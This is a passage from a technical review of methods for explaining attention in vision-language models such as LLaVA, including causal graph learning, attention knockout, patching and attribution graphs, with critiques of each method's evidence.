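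In one negative review, all three methods selected the word "bad". CLEANN also selected "but", which marks the turn from praise for the pizza to criticism. The baselines instead added "pizza" or "cinema", which, according to Rohekar and colleagues, clearly have no influence on the sentiment. This is a judgment about what the review means to a reader. One could separately test whether "pizza" influenced BERT by removing that word alone and rerunning the model. CLEANN's result provides some evidence of this kind. The method tries single words first, so its two-word answer implies that removing any one of the words directly connected to the prediction was not enough to change the label.

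The second experiment used BERT4Rec, a recommender trained on viewing histories from the MovieLens dataset. CLEANN's sets were smaller than Pure-Attention's in about 25% of sessions, larger in about 10%, and the same size in about 65%, so the improvement was less general than one might expect from the averages for reviews.

For the recommender, Rohekar and colleagues also checked which film replaced the original recommendation. An explanation for the top film should ideally affect only that film, so removing the films in the explanation should move the second-ranked film up to first. CLEANN's replacements tended to come from higher positions in the original top five than the baselines' did. This is a useful measure of how specific an explanation is, although removing fewer films would probably disturb the ranking less in any case.

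Set size measures how few tokens a particular search had to remove to change the output, not whether the edges in the graph are correct. A set of two tokens gets the same score whether they carried the evidence or removing them left a strange sentence that caused a model error.

A small set isn't always the better explanation. Suppose ten shirt patches are connected directly to the answer, and any one of them is enough for the model to answer "yellow". The full explaining set then contains all ten, and CLEANN would have to try all 1,022 smaller combinations of these patches before removing all ten together.

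Rohekar and colleagues describe the tokens in an explaining set as "solely responsible" for the prediction, but the rerun shows only that the model needed something in the set, given the rest of the input. It doesn't show that the set would be enough by itself. Chen and colleagues use a search that scores image regions on both properties, without an attention graph, to find compact regions that are sufficient for the generated token and indispensable to it.

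### The yellow shirt in LLaVA

Until 2024, each published example of the method used only one kind of data, either text or recommendations. Stan and colleagues then added CLEANN to LVLM-Interpret and applied it to LLaVA's answer "The man's shirt is yellow."

To explain "yellow", the method selects the 50 image tokens, out of 576 (less than 9%), with the highest attention values for that word. Each selected token becomes a node, and the graph represents generating "yellow" as depending on the presence of these tokens. The method then learns a partial ancestral graph from the last layer's attention matrix, using head 24 in the published example, and extracts from it the PI-tree with "yellow" as its root.

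In Rohekar and colleagues' account of decoders, each head in the last layer corresponds to its own causal model, and these models together generate the sequence. The graph for head 24 is therefore one of several for the same answer, and choosing another head or a number other than 50 could change the graph. The choice of nodes also matters because the example shows only image tokens. In the three-token shirt example, leaving out "color" would keep the direct edge between the patch and the answer, since no test could hold the word fixed.

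Stan and colleagues show the photograph five times. The first picture marks the 50 tokens with the most attention. The others mark the tokens within a "search distance" of one, two, three and four edges from "yellow". The tree contains double-headed edges and edges with undetermined marks.

These search distances differ from r in the original algorithm, where r is the number of tokens in a set. Suppose eight patches are connected directly to "yellow". The picture for distance 1 would mark all eight, while CLEANN at r = 1 would remove them one at a time. It would remove all eight together only at r = 8, and only if no smaller set had already changed the answer.

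A search that stops when the answer changes also produces one set, whereas the four pictures show a neighborhood that keeps growing. The tool lets users enlarge or shrink the set. *LVLM-Intrepret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that users can set the search distance by hand to examine the output. Removing a set that a user chose this way would not necessarily change "yellow" to another word.

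Stan and colleagues don't report masking any of the marked sets and rerunning LLaVA. They write that masking the explaining tokens would lead the model to name a different color, but this is only what an explaining set is supposed to do. Their more cautious wording, that changing these tokens "may change the generated token", fits the evidence better. They also write that the approach relies solely on attention values in the last layer. That describes how they learn the graph, but the full CLEANN algorithm also has to rerun the model for every candidate set.

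The material published alongside the paper doesn't include the missing result. The project page by Stan and colleagues shows attention and relevancy maps but no causal graph. Shao-Yen Tseng, one of the tool's developers, claims in Intel's announcement of it that relevancy maps and causal graphs help identify the causal relationship between image patches and output, but he describes no test of this.

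Recoloring the shirt, as Stan and colleagues did, doesn't test the set either, because it changes the whole shirt, including any patches the graph left out. LLaVA's answer would have changed in the same way even if the graph had selected patches of the wall.

Researchers could test the graph directly by masking the marked tokens, giving LLaVA the same question and the words "The man's shirt is", and checking whether "yellow" is still the most probable next token. They could then repeat the test with the same number of tokens drawn at random from the rest of the 50. If both kinds of masking changed the answer equally often over many images, the graph would have added nothing to the attention ranking. The tool's code is public, according to a developer in the forum thread *Any plan for open-source "LVLM-Intrepret"?*, so other researchers can run this test.

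### Later work on vision-language models

At least one later study, *SurgXBench* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), has used CLEANN on a multimodal model. It examines how six vision-language models, including LLaVA-v1.5-7B, recognize surgical instruments and what surgeons do with them. *SurgXBench* combines CLEANN with gradient-weighted attention rollout and Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps from gradients. It describes CLEANN as a way to find the tokens that would change the output if masked.

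When a model names instruments, Cheng and colleagues measure how well the explanation matches the image. They take the highest-scoring part of a Grad-CAM heat map and calculate how much of it falls inside the boxes that annotators drew around the instruments. This can reveal cases where the model named the right instrument but the map highlighted another part of the image. The score doesn't test CLEANN's claim about masking, because it is calculated from a heat map without removing any tokens. A low score is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the model relied on the background or that the map was wrong.

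Cheng and colleagues conclude that surgical models often rely on weak contextual cues instead of clinically relevant evidence. They also designed an analysis that hides parts of the image chosen with heat maps, to investigate correct answers that may not depend on the relevant region. This kind of analysis can distinguish answers based on context from answers based on relevant evidence, since hiding background that the model didn't use should leave its answer unchanged.

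*CausalPrune* (2026) speeds up vision-language models by discarding image tokens. It assumes a causal graph rather than learning one from attention. In this graph, all image tokens share a common cause, the image itself. The method measures a token's importance by masking it, and the paper argues that attention is a biased estimate of this importance. The queries and keys learn correlations from the training data, so a token can receive attention merely because it tends to occur with an important one.

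CLEANN's independence tests are meant to remove this kind of indirect association. But the tests calculate their correlations from the same attention weights, which in the LLaVA example also determine which 50 tokens enter the graph. The bias that *CausalPrune* describes could therefore affect both the nodes and the edges. Rerunning the model without a selected set of tokens would show if removing them makes no difference to the answer, but it couldn't recover an important patch that was left out because it ranked 51st by attention.

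## Establishing edges by intervening on the model

CLEANN removes tokens from the input only after it has learned its graph, and it never tests individual edges. In the fourth view of attention graphs, an edge from the shirt patch to the answer is causal only if changing that edge and letting everything after it run as usual changes the output.

The argument for this view is that anyone with access to a frozen model can rerun it and measure an edge's effect instead of inferring it from weights. The rerun also includes the value vectors, the residual connections and the feed-forward networks, which the other views approximate or leave out. In the earlier case of equal value vectors, for example, the test correctly shows that blocking the edge to the patch has no effect.

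### Attention knockout

A widely used test is attention knockout, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced for text models. A decoder already sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, and knockout does the same to edges that the experimenter chooses. To stop position r from attending to position c in one layer, it sets

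M(r, c) = −∞

in the mask M of every head in that layer. The softmax turns this into a weight of zero and rescales the rest of the row to sum to 1. The experimenter then compares the probability of the original answer with and without the block.

In the shirt example, blocking the answer position's attention to the patch changes its weights from (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) to (0, 1/3, 2/3), so the test also makes two other edges a third stronger. Only 0.75 of the 0.92 drop in the score for "yellow" calculated earlier is the patch's lost contribution. The other 0.17 is the net effect of the extra weight on "color", which lowers the score, and on the answer position, which raises it slightly. Setting the patch's weight to zero after the softmax would lower the score by exactly 0.75, but the weights would then sum to 0.75 instead of 1, which never happens in normal operation.

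Blocking an edge in one layer may have little effect, because the same information can pass in the next layer. Geva and colleagues therefore block a window of neighboring layers, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 and five of the 28 in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Stopping the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Stopping it from attending to the other words cut the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. They concluded that the last position first takes in the relation ("is owned by") and then uses it to extract the answer from the subject.

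### The route from image to answer in LLaVA

Zhang and colleagues brought knockout to multimodal models in 2024, using four LLaVA models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their questions came from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. They chose six question types that the models answered well, with an average of 920 image-question pairs each, and analyzed only pairs that the model answered correctly. They blocked attention between whole groups of tokens, such as all image tokens and all question tokens. (Their printed formula swaps the two groups. Taken literally, it would stop image tokens from attending to the question, which the causal mask already does. Their text describes the intended operation.)

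They found that information moves in stages. The question tokens take in general information from the whole image in the lower layers, then information from the regions that contain the relevant objects in the middle layers. In the higher layers, the last position reads the result from the question tokens. If the shirt question followed this route, the last position would get the color from question tokens such as "shirt" and would not need to read the patch.

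Knockout experiments by Neo and colleagues suggest a different route, in which the last position takes information directly from the image. Blocking that position's attention to the image made a model worse at identifying objects, according to Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. *What's in the Image?* separated the two routes by blocking image information from the generated tokens, the question tokens, or both while LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2 described images. According to Salazar and colleagues, its results showed that the text tokens hold enough information about the whole image to support a description.

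### Patching from a second image

Salazar and colleagues argue that knockout shows whether a model can answer without a route, but not whether it normally uses that route. To test the latter, they use patching. Suppose we have the photograph of the yellow shirt and a copy in which the shirt is purple. We run the model on the purple version with the same question and save its vectors. We then run it on the yellow version, but at some layer we replace the vectors at chosen positions with the saved ones. If the answer changes to "purple", the model was reading the color from those positions.

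The size of the effect is the restoration score

S = (P′ − P₀)/(P₁ − P₀)

where P₀ is the probability of "purple" in the ordinary run on the yellow version, P₁ its probability in the run on the purple version, and P′ its probability in the patched run. If these are 0.02, 0.92 and 0.47, the score is 0.5, so patching has moved the model halfway to the other answer.

They tested three tasks, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. The model had to identify an object (recognition), locate one object relative to another (relations), or locate an object in the image (localization). Each task had 400 synthetic images of colored shapes and a set of natural images that varied in size. For the natural relations and localization images, they made the second image by flipping the first horizontally, which turns "left" into "right".

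In one experiment they patched all question tokens in every layer and left the image tokens unchanged, so that the two groups supported different answers. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the one the question tokens supported, and how many percentage points accuracy changed when they used knockout to block one route in every layer.

| Task | Images | Answer follows question tokens | Image → answer blocked | Image → question blocked | Question → answer blocked |
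|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Natural | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations | Synthetic | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations | Natural | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization | Synthetic | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | Natural | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

The patching results suggest that the route information takes from the image to the answer depends on the task. For recognition, it moves directly from the image tokens to the last position, and patching the question tokens has no effect at any layer. For relations, it moves into the question tokens in the intermediate layers, after which patching the image tokens no longer changes the answer. In localization, it takes the direct route with simple shapes but goes through the question tokens with natural images. The pattern also held in Qwen3-VL models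 with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted recognition towards the route through the question, while paraphrases that kept the same task and answer format had little effect. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues found only that route. Three of their six question types offer options, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and another asks where something is in a natural image.

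None of the three tasks involves naming a color, so we can't tell from them which route a model uses to answer the shirt question. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the closest evidence that Salazar and colleagues cite, found a direct route when models named the color of a square in a controlled image.

### Backup routes

The recognition results pose the most serious problem for the fourth view. Patching indicates that the last position gets information about the object directly from the image, yet blocking that route doesn't reduce accuracy. If an edge is causal only when changing it changes the output, the edges on this route aren't causal, even though the model apparently uses them every time.

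Salazar and colleagues attribute the result to a backup route through the question tokens. To test this, they replaced the image with random noise and patched in the question tokens' vectors from a run with the real image. The model then recognized every synthetic object and 81.9% of the natural ones, so the question tokens already contained the information. In the shirt example, "color" could likewise be a backup for the patch.

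A knockout that changes nothing therefore doesn't show that the edge was unused. One remedy is to block the suspected routes together, so that none can compensate for another. Each knockout in the table blocks only one route and leaves open the route through the tokens that mark the format of the conversation. Salazar and colleagues note that image information might pass through these tokens, which could be why blocking the question from the answer position had so little effect.

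Their other remedy is to combine knockout with patching, but patching is also ambiguous. When the question tokens indicate one object and the image tokens another, the answer shows which group prevails when they conflict. The other group might still contribute when the two agree, as they do in an ordinary run. Salazar and colleagues describe the question tokens as a secondary source, which is better than saying that recognition relies entirely on the direct route.

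The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are harder to explain. They report that patching also shows a direct route for recognition in this model. But when they blocked the question tokens from attending to the image, accuracy on synthetic shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. Blocking the supposedly dominant direct route lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. The direct route was still open when the model failed, so a flexible backup doesn't explain the drop. The model may need image information in the question tokens to find the right object, or the block may have disturbed those tokens so much that the last position could no longer use them. Since LLaVA is the model in the shirt example, a single knockout or patching result would be weak evidence for any edge in that example's graph.

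### Answers with many tokens

The studies of Zhang and Salazar measure short answers. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, extend knockout to captions and step-by-step reasoning. The difficulty is that the probability of a long answer is a product of many token probabilities, so small changes multiply. If a block lowers each token's probability by 5%, the probability of a 125-token answer falls by 99.84%. They therefore take the L-th root of the probability of an L-token answer before measuring the change:

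Δ = 100 · (p̂^(1/L) − p^(1/L))/p^(1/L)

where p is the probability without the block and p̂ the probability with it. In the example, Δ is −5%, whatever the length of the answer.

They applied this to LLaVA-1.5-13B, Llama 3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blocking nine layers at a time. The three tasks were reading text in photographs (TextVQA), captioning images (COCO 2014) and using written reasoning to answer questions about charts (ChartQA). They used about 2,000 correctly answered examples for each model and task, except for LLaVA on charts, where they had 400.

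In all three models, image information enters the text tokens in the early to middle layers. In LLaVA this transfer begins in the earliest layers and has two stages, as Zhang and colleagues found. It has one stage in the other two models, starting at the first cross-attention layers in Llama and occurring in the middle layers in Qwen. These positions are approximate, because a window of nine layers covers almost a third of Qwen's depth. For captions and for text in photographs, the last position also receives information directly from the image after this transfer, and in Qwen this direct flow is stronger in the final layers.

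The chart questions show why generated tokens belong in the graph. When Saporita and colleagues gave the models their completed reasoning and measured only the final answer, blocking image information from the text had much less effect. Llama and Qwen took the answer almost entirely from text. A graph that linked the final answer only to the image and the question would omit the written steps that contain the evidence.

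They also measured the effect on single words. In Llama's chart reasoning, blocking the text from the image lowered the probability of "examine" by 76.9% and of "the" by 7.1%. In LLaVA's captions, the drops were 81.8% for "that" and 1.3% for "food". Saporita and colleagues conclude that words for procedures and relations depend strongly on visual input, while articles and prepositions follow from language patterns. They attribute the small drop for "food" to phrases such as "a plate of food", where the earlier words make it easy to predict.

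The conclusion about "examine" seems doubtful, because the word doesn't describe anything in a chart. A model about to write "we must examine the chart" could just as well write "look at", and any disturbance can move probability from one phrase to the other. Patching in vectors from a different chart could test whether the word depends on what the chart shows. If "examine" stays as probable as before, it doesn't, however much knockout lowers its probability.

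### Turning down groups of similar tokens

Knockout between whole groups can't show which patches matter. But blocking one patch at a time can miss patches that duplicate each other, like the ten shirt patches in the earlier example. *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) deals with this redundancy by weakening similar tokens together.

AtMan goes through the input tokens one at a time. For each token i, it finds every token k whose initial vector has a cosine similarity s of at least 0.7 with that of token i. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.) It then multiplies the attention scores for token k, before the softmax, by

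1 − 0.9s

in every layer and head. Token i itself has a similarity of 1, so its scores shrink to a tenth, while those of a token with a similarity of 0.7 shrink to 37%. Tokens below the threshold keep their scores. AtMan reruns the model and records how much the cross-entropy of the answer rises, which is how much its log-probability falls. In a text example, the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" gave the continuation "fries" a cross-entropy of 1.72, and "burgers" received the highest influence score, 14.2.

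For the shirt, AtMan would probably weaken all ten patches at once and find an effect that a gradient or a single-patch test would miss. But AtMan weakens a token's influence on every later position, so its score measures the effect of the token, not of any particular edge. Patches with similar vectors may also carry different evidence. For example, AtMan might group a yellow curtain with the shirt patches and give it part of the credit.

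Multiplying scores has another problem. The softmax depends only on the differences between the scores in a row, but the effect of multiplying a score depends on its actual value. The weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) can come from any of the rows below, and the last column shows how the patch's weight changes when we multiply its score by 0.1.

| Scores for patch, "color" and answer position | Patch's weight before | Patch's weight after |
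|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2.69 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −2, −2, −1.31 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The operation weakens the patch in the first case, does nothing in the second and strengthens it in the third. Subtracting a constant from the score would always weaken the patch. How much this matters depends on how often a model's scores are negative.

Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on MAGMA, a 6-billion-parameter vision-language model, using 27,871 images in which annotators had outlined the objects. AtMan's mean average precision was 65.5, compared with 60.5 for integrated gradients and 58.3 for Chefer, Gur and Wolf's 2021 relevance propagation method. But the outlined objects covered 56% of the image on average, so a random ranking would score around 56 under the usual definition of average precision. On text questions, AtMan scored 73.7 and Chefer's method scored 72.7.

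These scores measure plausibility, meaning whether a map matches the object. Deiseroth and colleagues also used precision and recall to choose AtMan's factor of 0.9 and threshold of 0.7. They preferred scaling to complete masking because masking gave unsatisfactory results. Scaling may produce better outlines without necessarily being a better measure of what the model used.

### A graph over prompt and generated tokens

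Each of these methods tests a token or a route separately, but a long answer may depend on the prompt through several earlier steps. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) combine step-by-step results into one graph with a method called CAGE, which they built and tested for text models.

CAGE builds a graph with a node for each prompt token and each generated token. Each edge runs from a token to a later generated token. The edge weights come from an existing attribution method, which scores how much each earlier token influenced each generated token. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the weights entering each generated token sum to 1.

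To explain a generated token, CAGE multiplies the weights along each path back to the prompt and adds up the paths. Suppose the model writes "shirt" and then "yellow", with these invented weights:

| Generated token | from the patch | from "color" | from "shirt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shirt" | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| "yellow" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The patch's total influence on "yellow" is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, and that of "color" is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. Looking only at direct edges would give 0.25 for each and discard the half that came through "shirt". If A is the matrix of edge weights, with empty rows for the prompt tokens, the totals for all tokens are

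Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

Rohekar and colleagues use the same sum over paths in their structural causal model, but here the edge weights come from an attribution method rather than a fitted causal model.

Whether an edge rests on an intervention depends on the method used to establish it. Walker and Ewetz tried five methods. Three change the text and measure the effect, for example by replacing a sentence with end-of-text tokens and recording the drop in log-probability. The other two are integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a blank input and the real one, and the product of integrated gradients and attention. To limit computation, they worked with whole sentences instead of tokens.

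Even with the first three, only the edges are measured. The path totals assume that influences multiply and add like shares, which Walker and Ewetz present as a useful simplification, not a description of the model's computation. The totals can also count an influence twice. Replacing a prompt sentence leaves the words of the earlier generated sentences in place, but the model recomputes the vectors at those positions. The measured "direct" effect can therefore include influence that passes through the earlier sentences, and CAGE also adds the paths through those sentences.

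The evaluation of CAGE covered Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets that involve retrieving facts or reasoning in several steps. The main test removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracked how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than summing direct edges in all 120 comparisons, most clearly when the edges came from replacing sentences. With those edges, on one set of long questions, the area under Qwen 3 8B's probability curve was 0.230 for CAGE and 0.305 for direct edges (lower is better). When the edges came from attention times integrated gradients, the areas were 0.369 and 0.383. Both methods used the same edge scores in each comparison, so the improvement must come from CAGE's use of paths.

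Their second test is less convincing. They added irrelevant sentences to math problems and counted how many of the relevant sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. But an explanation that gave every sentence the same credit could get a perfect score of 1, while the best score in the experiment was 0.635. In their published example, relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate. With four relevant sentences and three irrelevant ones, each would get a seventh of the credit. An equal share among the relevant sentences is a quarter, so each needs only an eighth to pass, and all four would.

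The two constraints on the weights also lose information. CAGE sets negative scores to zero because they made the path totals unstable, but this removes evidence against an answer. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives every generated token the same total credit to pass back, even a word such as "of" that barely depends on the prompt's content. On Qwen 3 8B, dropping the rescaling worsened the removal score for sentence replacement from 0.186 to 0.212 but slightly improved it for attention times integrated gradients, from 0.351 to 0.346.

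Applying CAGE to LLaVA would require dividing an image into units comparable to sentences. A person could use image regions, but would have to show that the totals don't depend on where the region boundaries fall.

### Cost and unfamiliar states

Testing every edge is impractical. A sequence of 600 tokens has 179,700 pairs of different positions, so a 24-layer model has about 4.3 million edges between them, even if we treat all heads in a layer as one. Each edge would need its own rerun, and we would have to test combinations of edges to account for backup routes. The studies above group tokens instead, which is why each of Salazar and colleagues' experiments took only a few hours, mostly on a single graphics processor. But the resulting graph has edges such as "image to question", which can't show whether the shirt or the wall mattered.

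AtMan is a compromise that reruns the model once per image token. Deiseroth and colleagues report that this takes one to three seconds for an image of 144 tokens, about ten times as long as Chefer's gradient-based method. But AtMan needs hardly more memory than an ordinary forward pass, while the gradient method needs more than twice as much. One could also use attention weights to choose a few edges and test only those, but whether large weights identify the edges that matter would have to be tested separately.

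The other common objection is that interventions put the model in states that did not occur in training. If a model always had access to the image, the way it fails when we block the image may reveal little about how it normally works. Deiseroth and colleagues reply that AtMan leaves the value vectors unchanged, which avoids the shift caused by obscuring part of the input. They are right about the input, but scaling the same scores in every layer and head also produces attention patterns that the model would not produce by itself, which changes the value vectors in later layers.

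Patching between two real images is a stronger reply, because every inserted vector comes from an ordinary run. The combination is still unusual, since the question tokens may encode an object on the left while the image tokens encode it on the right, but noise images are even further from normal. With a noise image and patched question tokens, Qwen3-VL-4B answered "center" in 399 of 400 synthetic localization tests, although the object was never in the center. The correct direction still ranked first among the four permitted answers every time. The question tokens were therefore enough to locate the object only if we ignore answers outside the permitted four.

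A matched control can reduce the uncertainty. For the shirt, we could block attention from the answer position to the shirt patches and, in a separate run, to the same number of wall patches with the same total attention weight. Both blocks shift the same amount of attention to other tokens, so a larger drop for the shirt would be better evidence that the answer depended on information from the shirt patches. A similar drop for both would suggest that the disturbance itself changed the answer.

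## How the choice of tokens, heads and search distance shapes the graph

A frozen model computes one fixed set of attention weights for a given image, question and answer, but an analyst can build many different graphs from those weights. The analyst chooses which tokens to include, which row represents the answer, which layer and head to read, what counts as an edge and how far from the answer to search. If two reasonable sets of choices give different explanations of the answer "yellow", the difference comes from those choices, since the model's weights are the same in both cases.

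### Which tokens become nodes

The yellow-shirt graph starts from the 50 image tokens with the highest attention values for "yellow". Stan and colleagues use the causal search to improve on raw attention, but it can work only on the tokens that raw attention selected.

This selection can remove important tokens. In Yuan and colleagues' example, keeping only the 50 tokens with the highest direct scores would have dropped the officer's cap, which was decisive, before the search began.

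The selection can also add edges, because no test can hold a missing token fixed. Leaving out "color", for example, gives the patch a direct edge to the answer. Tokens before the image can influence many patches at once. If they are missing, they act as hidden common causes, and the search may connect unrelated patches.

### Attention sinks

The most likely hidden common causes are attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention but carry little relevant content. *SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) attributes them to the softmax, which makes a position's attention weights sum to 1 even when the other tokens contain little relevant information. The surplus tends to go to the first tokens, which every later position can attend to. Punctuation marks and words such as "and" also act as sinks. Text and image tokens share the same total, so attention to sinks leaves less for the image.

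Shukla and Kira connect sinks to hallucinations, meaning descriptions of things that aren't in the image. They found that 88.4% of hallucination errors occurred within five tokens after a sink. But their method identifies sinks from a list of punctuation marks and connecting words, which are common in any text. If one appeared every eight tokens, 62.5% of all tokens would fall within five tokens after a sink anyway.

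In the yellow-shirt example, the list of 50 nodes contains only image tokens. This excludes commas and the start token (a marker that opens the sequence), but sinks among the image tokens can still fill the list. *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (Xi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites Kang and colleagues' 2025 work on such visual sinks as evidence that models often give too little attention to the informative parts of an image.

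Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, found a similar problem in the image encoder of LLaVA-OneVision, which attended to the same set of positions for many different images. They computed the average attention map over their dataset, subtracted it from each image's map and kept only the positive differences. This removes a fixed bias towards certain positions, but it also lowers the score of any position that is informative in most images, such as the center of a photograph.

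For the language model, Merlo and colleagues used a common remedy. They set the column for the start token to zero in each layer's attention matrix and rescaled every row to sum to 1. Within one row, this multiplies all the remaining weights by the same factor, so it can't change which 50 image tokens rank highest in a single layer. It can change the ranking when the analyst averages over layers, as in this invented example:

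| | Start token | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Second layer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average of the two | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Average after zeroing the start token | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Patch A moves into first place because zeroing gives both layers equal influence, although the first layer paid almost no attention to the image.

The effect on the causal search is larger. Suppose two patches each give 0.8 of their attention to the start token, 0.2 to themselves and nothing to each other. Their rows have a correlation of 0.94 because both contain the same large entry. Holding the start token fixed would reduce the correlation to zero, but the search can't do this unless the start token is a node. Zeroing its column before calculating the correlations also gives zero, so this one preprocessing step determines whether the graph connects the two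 patches.

Stan and colleagues write that they learn the graph from the last layer's full attention matrix, and they don't mention zeroing. If they calculated the correlations before dropping the other tokens, a strong sink outside the 50 nodes could have produced many of the edges between patches.

### Which row stands for the answer

The word "yellow" has a predicting row, which the model computes before choosing the word, and its own row, which it computes afterwards. Stan and colleagues' paper doesn't specify which of the two LVLM-Interpret uses. The tool stores the attention weights while the model generates its answer, one step per token. The step that outputs "yellow" contains the predicting row, and the next step contains the word's own row, so the choice could depend on which of these steps the code reads.

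Other papers differ on which row to use. Rohekar and colleagues use the predicting row in their account of decoders. Xi and colleagues also define the weights for an answer token over the tokens before it. Merlo and colleagues keep the row for "the newly generated token", which seems to mean the token's own row. If so, their attention map for the answer "laptop" comes from a computation the model ran after choosing the word.

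To find out which row a tool uses, we can stop the model immediately after it outputs "yellow", before the word has a row of its own. If the tool still returns the same graph, it must be using the predicting row.

### Which layer and which head

Rohekar and colleagues read only the last layer because it is the last place where tokens can affect one another. According to Mehri and colleagues, early work on vision transformers also used the last layer's raw attention weights as a map of importance, but other researchers later questioned this because attention is only a small part of each layer. However, *GLIMPSE* (2025), a paper on explaining vision-language models, notes that rollout, which combines attention across all the layers, amplifies noise, especially in deep networks.

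Xi and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice could matter. They replaced the attention scores in selected layers and heads with random noise and measured accuracy on VMC-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn from 20 datasets. To select heads, they ranked them by how much attention each gave to tokens outside the image.

| Model | Where noise replaced the scores | Accuracy (%) |
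|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Nowhere | 48.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Layers 2–7, middle 60% of heads | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Layers 18–23, middle 60% of heads | 50.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Layers 22–31, middle 60% of heads | 49.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Nowhere | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Layers 21–27, the 30% of heads most focused on text | 47.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Layers 21–27, the next 30% of heads | 67.8 |
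| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Layers 21–27, all heads | 30.1 |

(Xi and colleagues' text describes the result for layers 22–31 as a drop of 0.5%, but 49.3 is slightly above the accuracy of the unchanged model.)

LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model in the yellow-shirt example, has layers numbered 0 to 31. Noise in 60% of the heads in its last ten layers didn't lower its accuracy, although a causal search on one of those heads would have been analyzing random numbers. We therefore can't assume that an arbitrary head in the last layer had anything to do with the answer. Head 24 may still have contributed to "yellow", because 40% of the heads had no noise and equal accuracy over thousands of questions can hide changes in individual answers.

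The results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B are another reason not to ignore the late layers. Adding noise to all heads in those layers reduced accuracy almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Most of the drop seems to come from the heads that attend mainly to text, which a graph of image tokens would describe poorly.

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads per layer, so the causal method gives 32 graphs for the last layer alone. Stan and colleagues show one of them without explaining why they chose it. Researchers could choose a head using the confidence score from the board-game experiments, for example by always showing the head with the highest score, but the score doesn't measure whether the edges are correct.

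Other rules for choosing layers and heads can bias the graph toward a particular result. Shukla and Kira use the head that gives the most attention to the image. This suits their aim of checking which image region a phrase refers to, but a graph from that head would exaggerate the image's role in the answer. They also compare layers by how well the attention maps overlap with boxes annotators drew around objects. Choosing a layer this way favors maps that look right to a person, whether or not the model relied on that layer.

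Merlo and colleagues report that attention to the named object peaks in layers 7 to 15. These are layers of the image encoder, because they averaged the language model's attention over all its layers and calculated a separate result only for each encoder layer. The peak therefore doesn't help us choose a layer of the language model, although they relate it to findings about the middle layers of LLaVA's language model.

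### Fixed thresholds and the patch graphs

Once the tokens, layer and head are chosen, the graph still needs a rule for which pairs of tokens get an edge. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, which Xi and colleagues used to study how image patches interact inside the language model. For each layer, they averaged the attention matrix over all heads, kept only the attention between patches, and drew an edge wherever the average weight was at least 0.1.

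This threshold favors some edges over others. Each patch's attention sums to 1, so it can have edges to at most ten other patches. In a model with 32 heads, an edge requires at least four heads to attend to the same patch, even if they give it all their attention, because three would average only 0.094. Early patches reach 0.1 more easily than late ones because they divide their attention among fewer tokens. If a patch gives 0.8 of its attention to the start token and 0.05 to another patch, there is no edge between the two patches, but zeroing the start token and rescaling the remaining weights would raise the 0.05 to 0.25 and create one.

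Xi and colleagues used the graphs to test whether models attend to the right part of an image. They took questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, and defined the key region as all patches touched by the object's human-annotated box. They then calculated the share of each graph's edges with at least one end in this region. The average was 13.1% for 100 correctly answered questions and 4.2% for 100 incorrectly answered ones. They conclude that models systematically misallocate visual attention when they answer incorrectly.

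Object size could also explain the difference. If a region covers a share p of the patches and edges fall at random, a share 1 − (1 − p)² of the edges will touch it. That gives 13.1% for a region covering 6.8% of the image and 4.2% for one covering 2.1%. Random edges could therefore produce the reported difference if the models failed mainly on small objects, which are presumably harder to recognize. Comparing right and wrong answers about objects of the same size would test this. POPE also asks about objects that aren't in the image and so have no box. Xi and colleagues don't say how they treated these cases.

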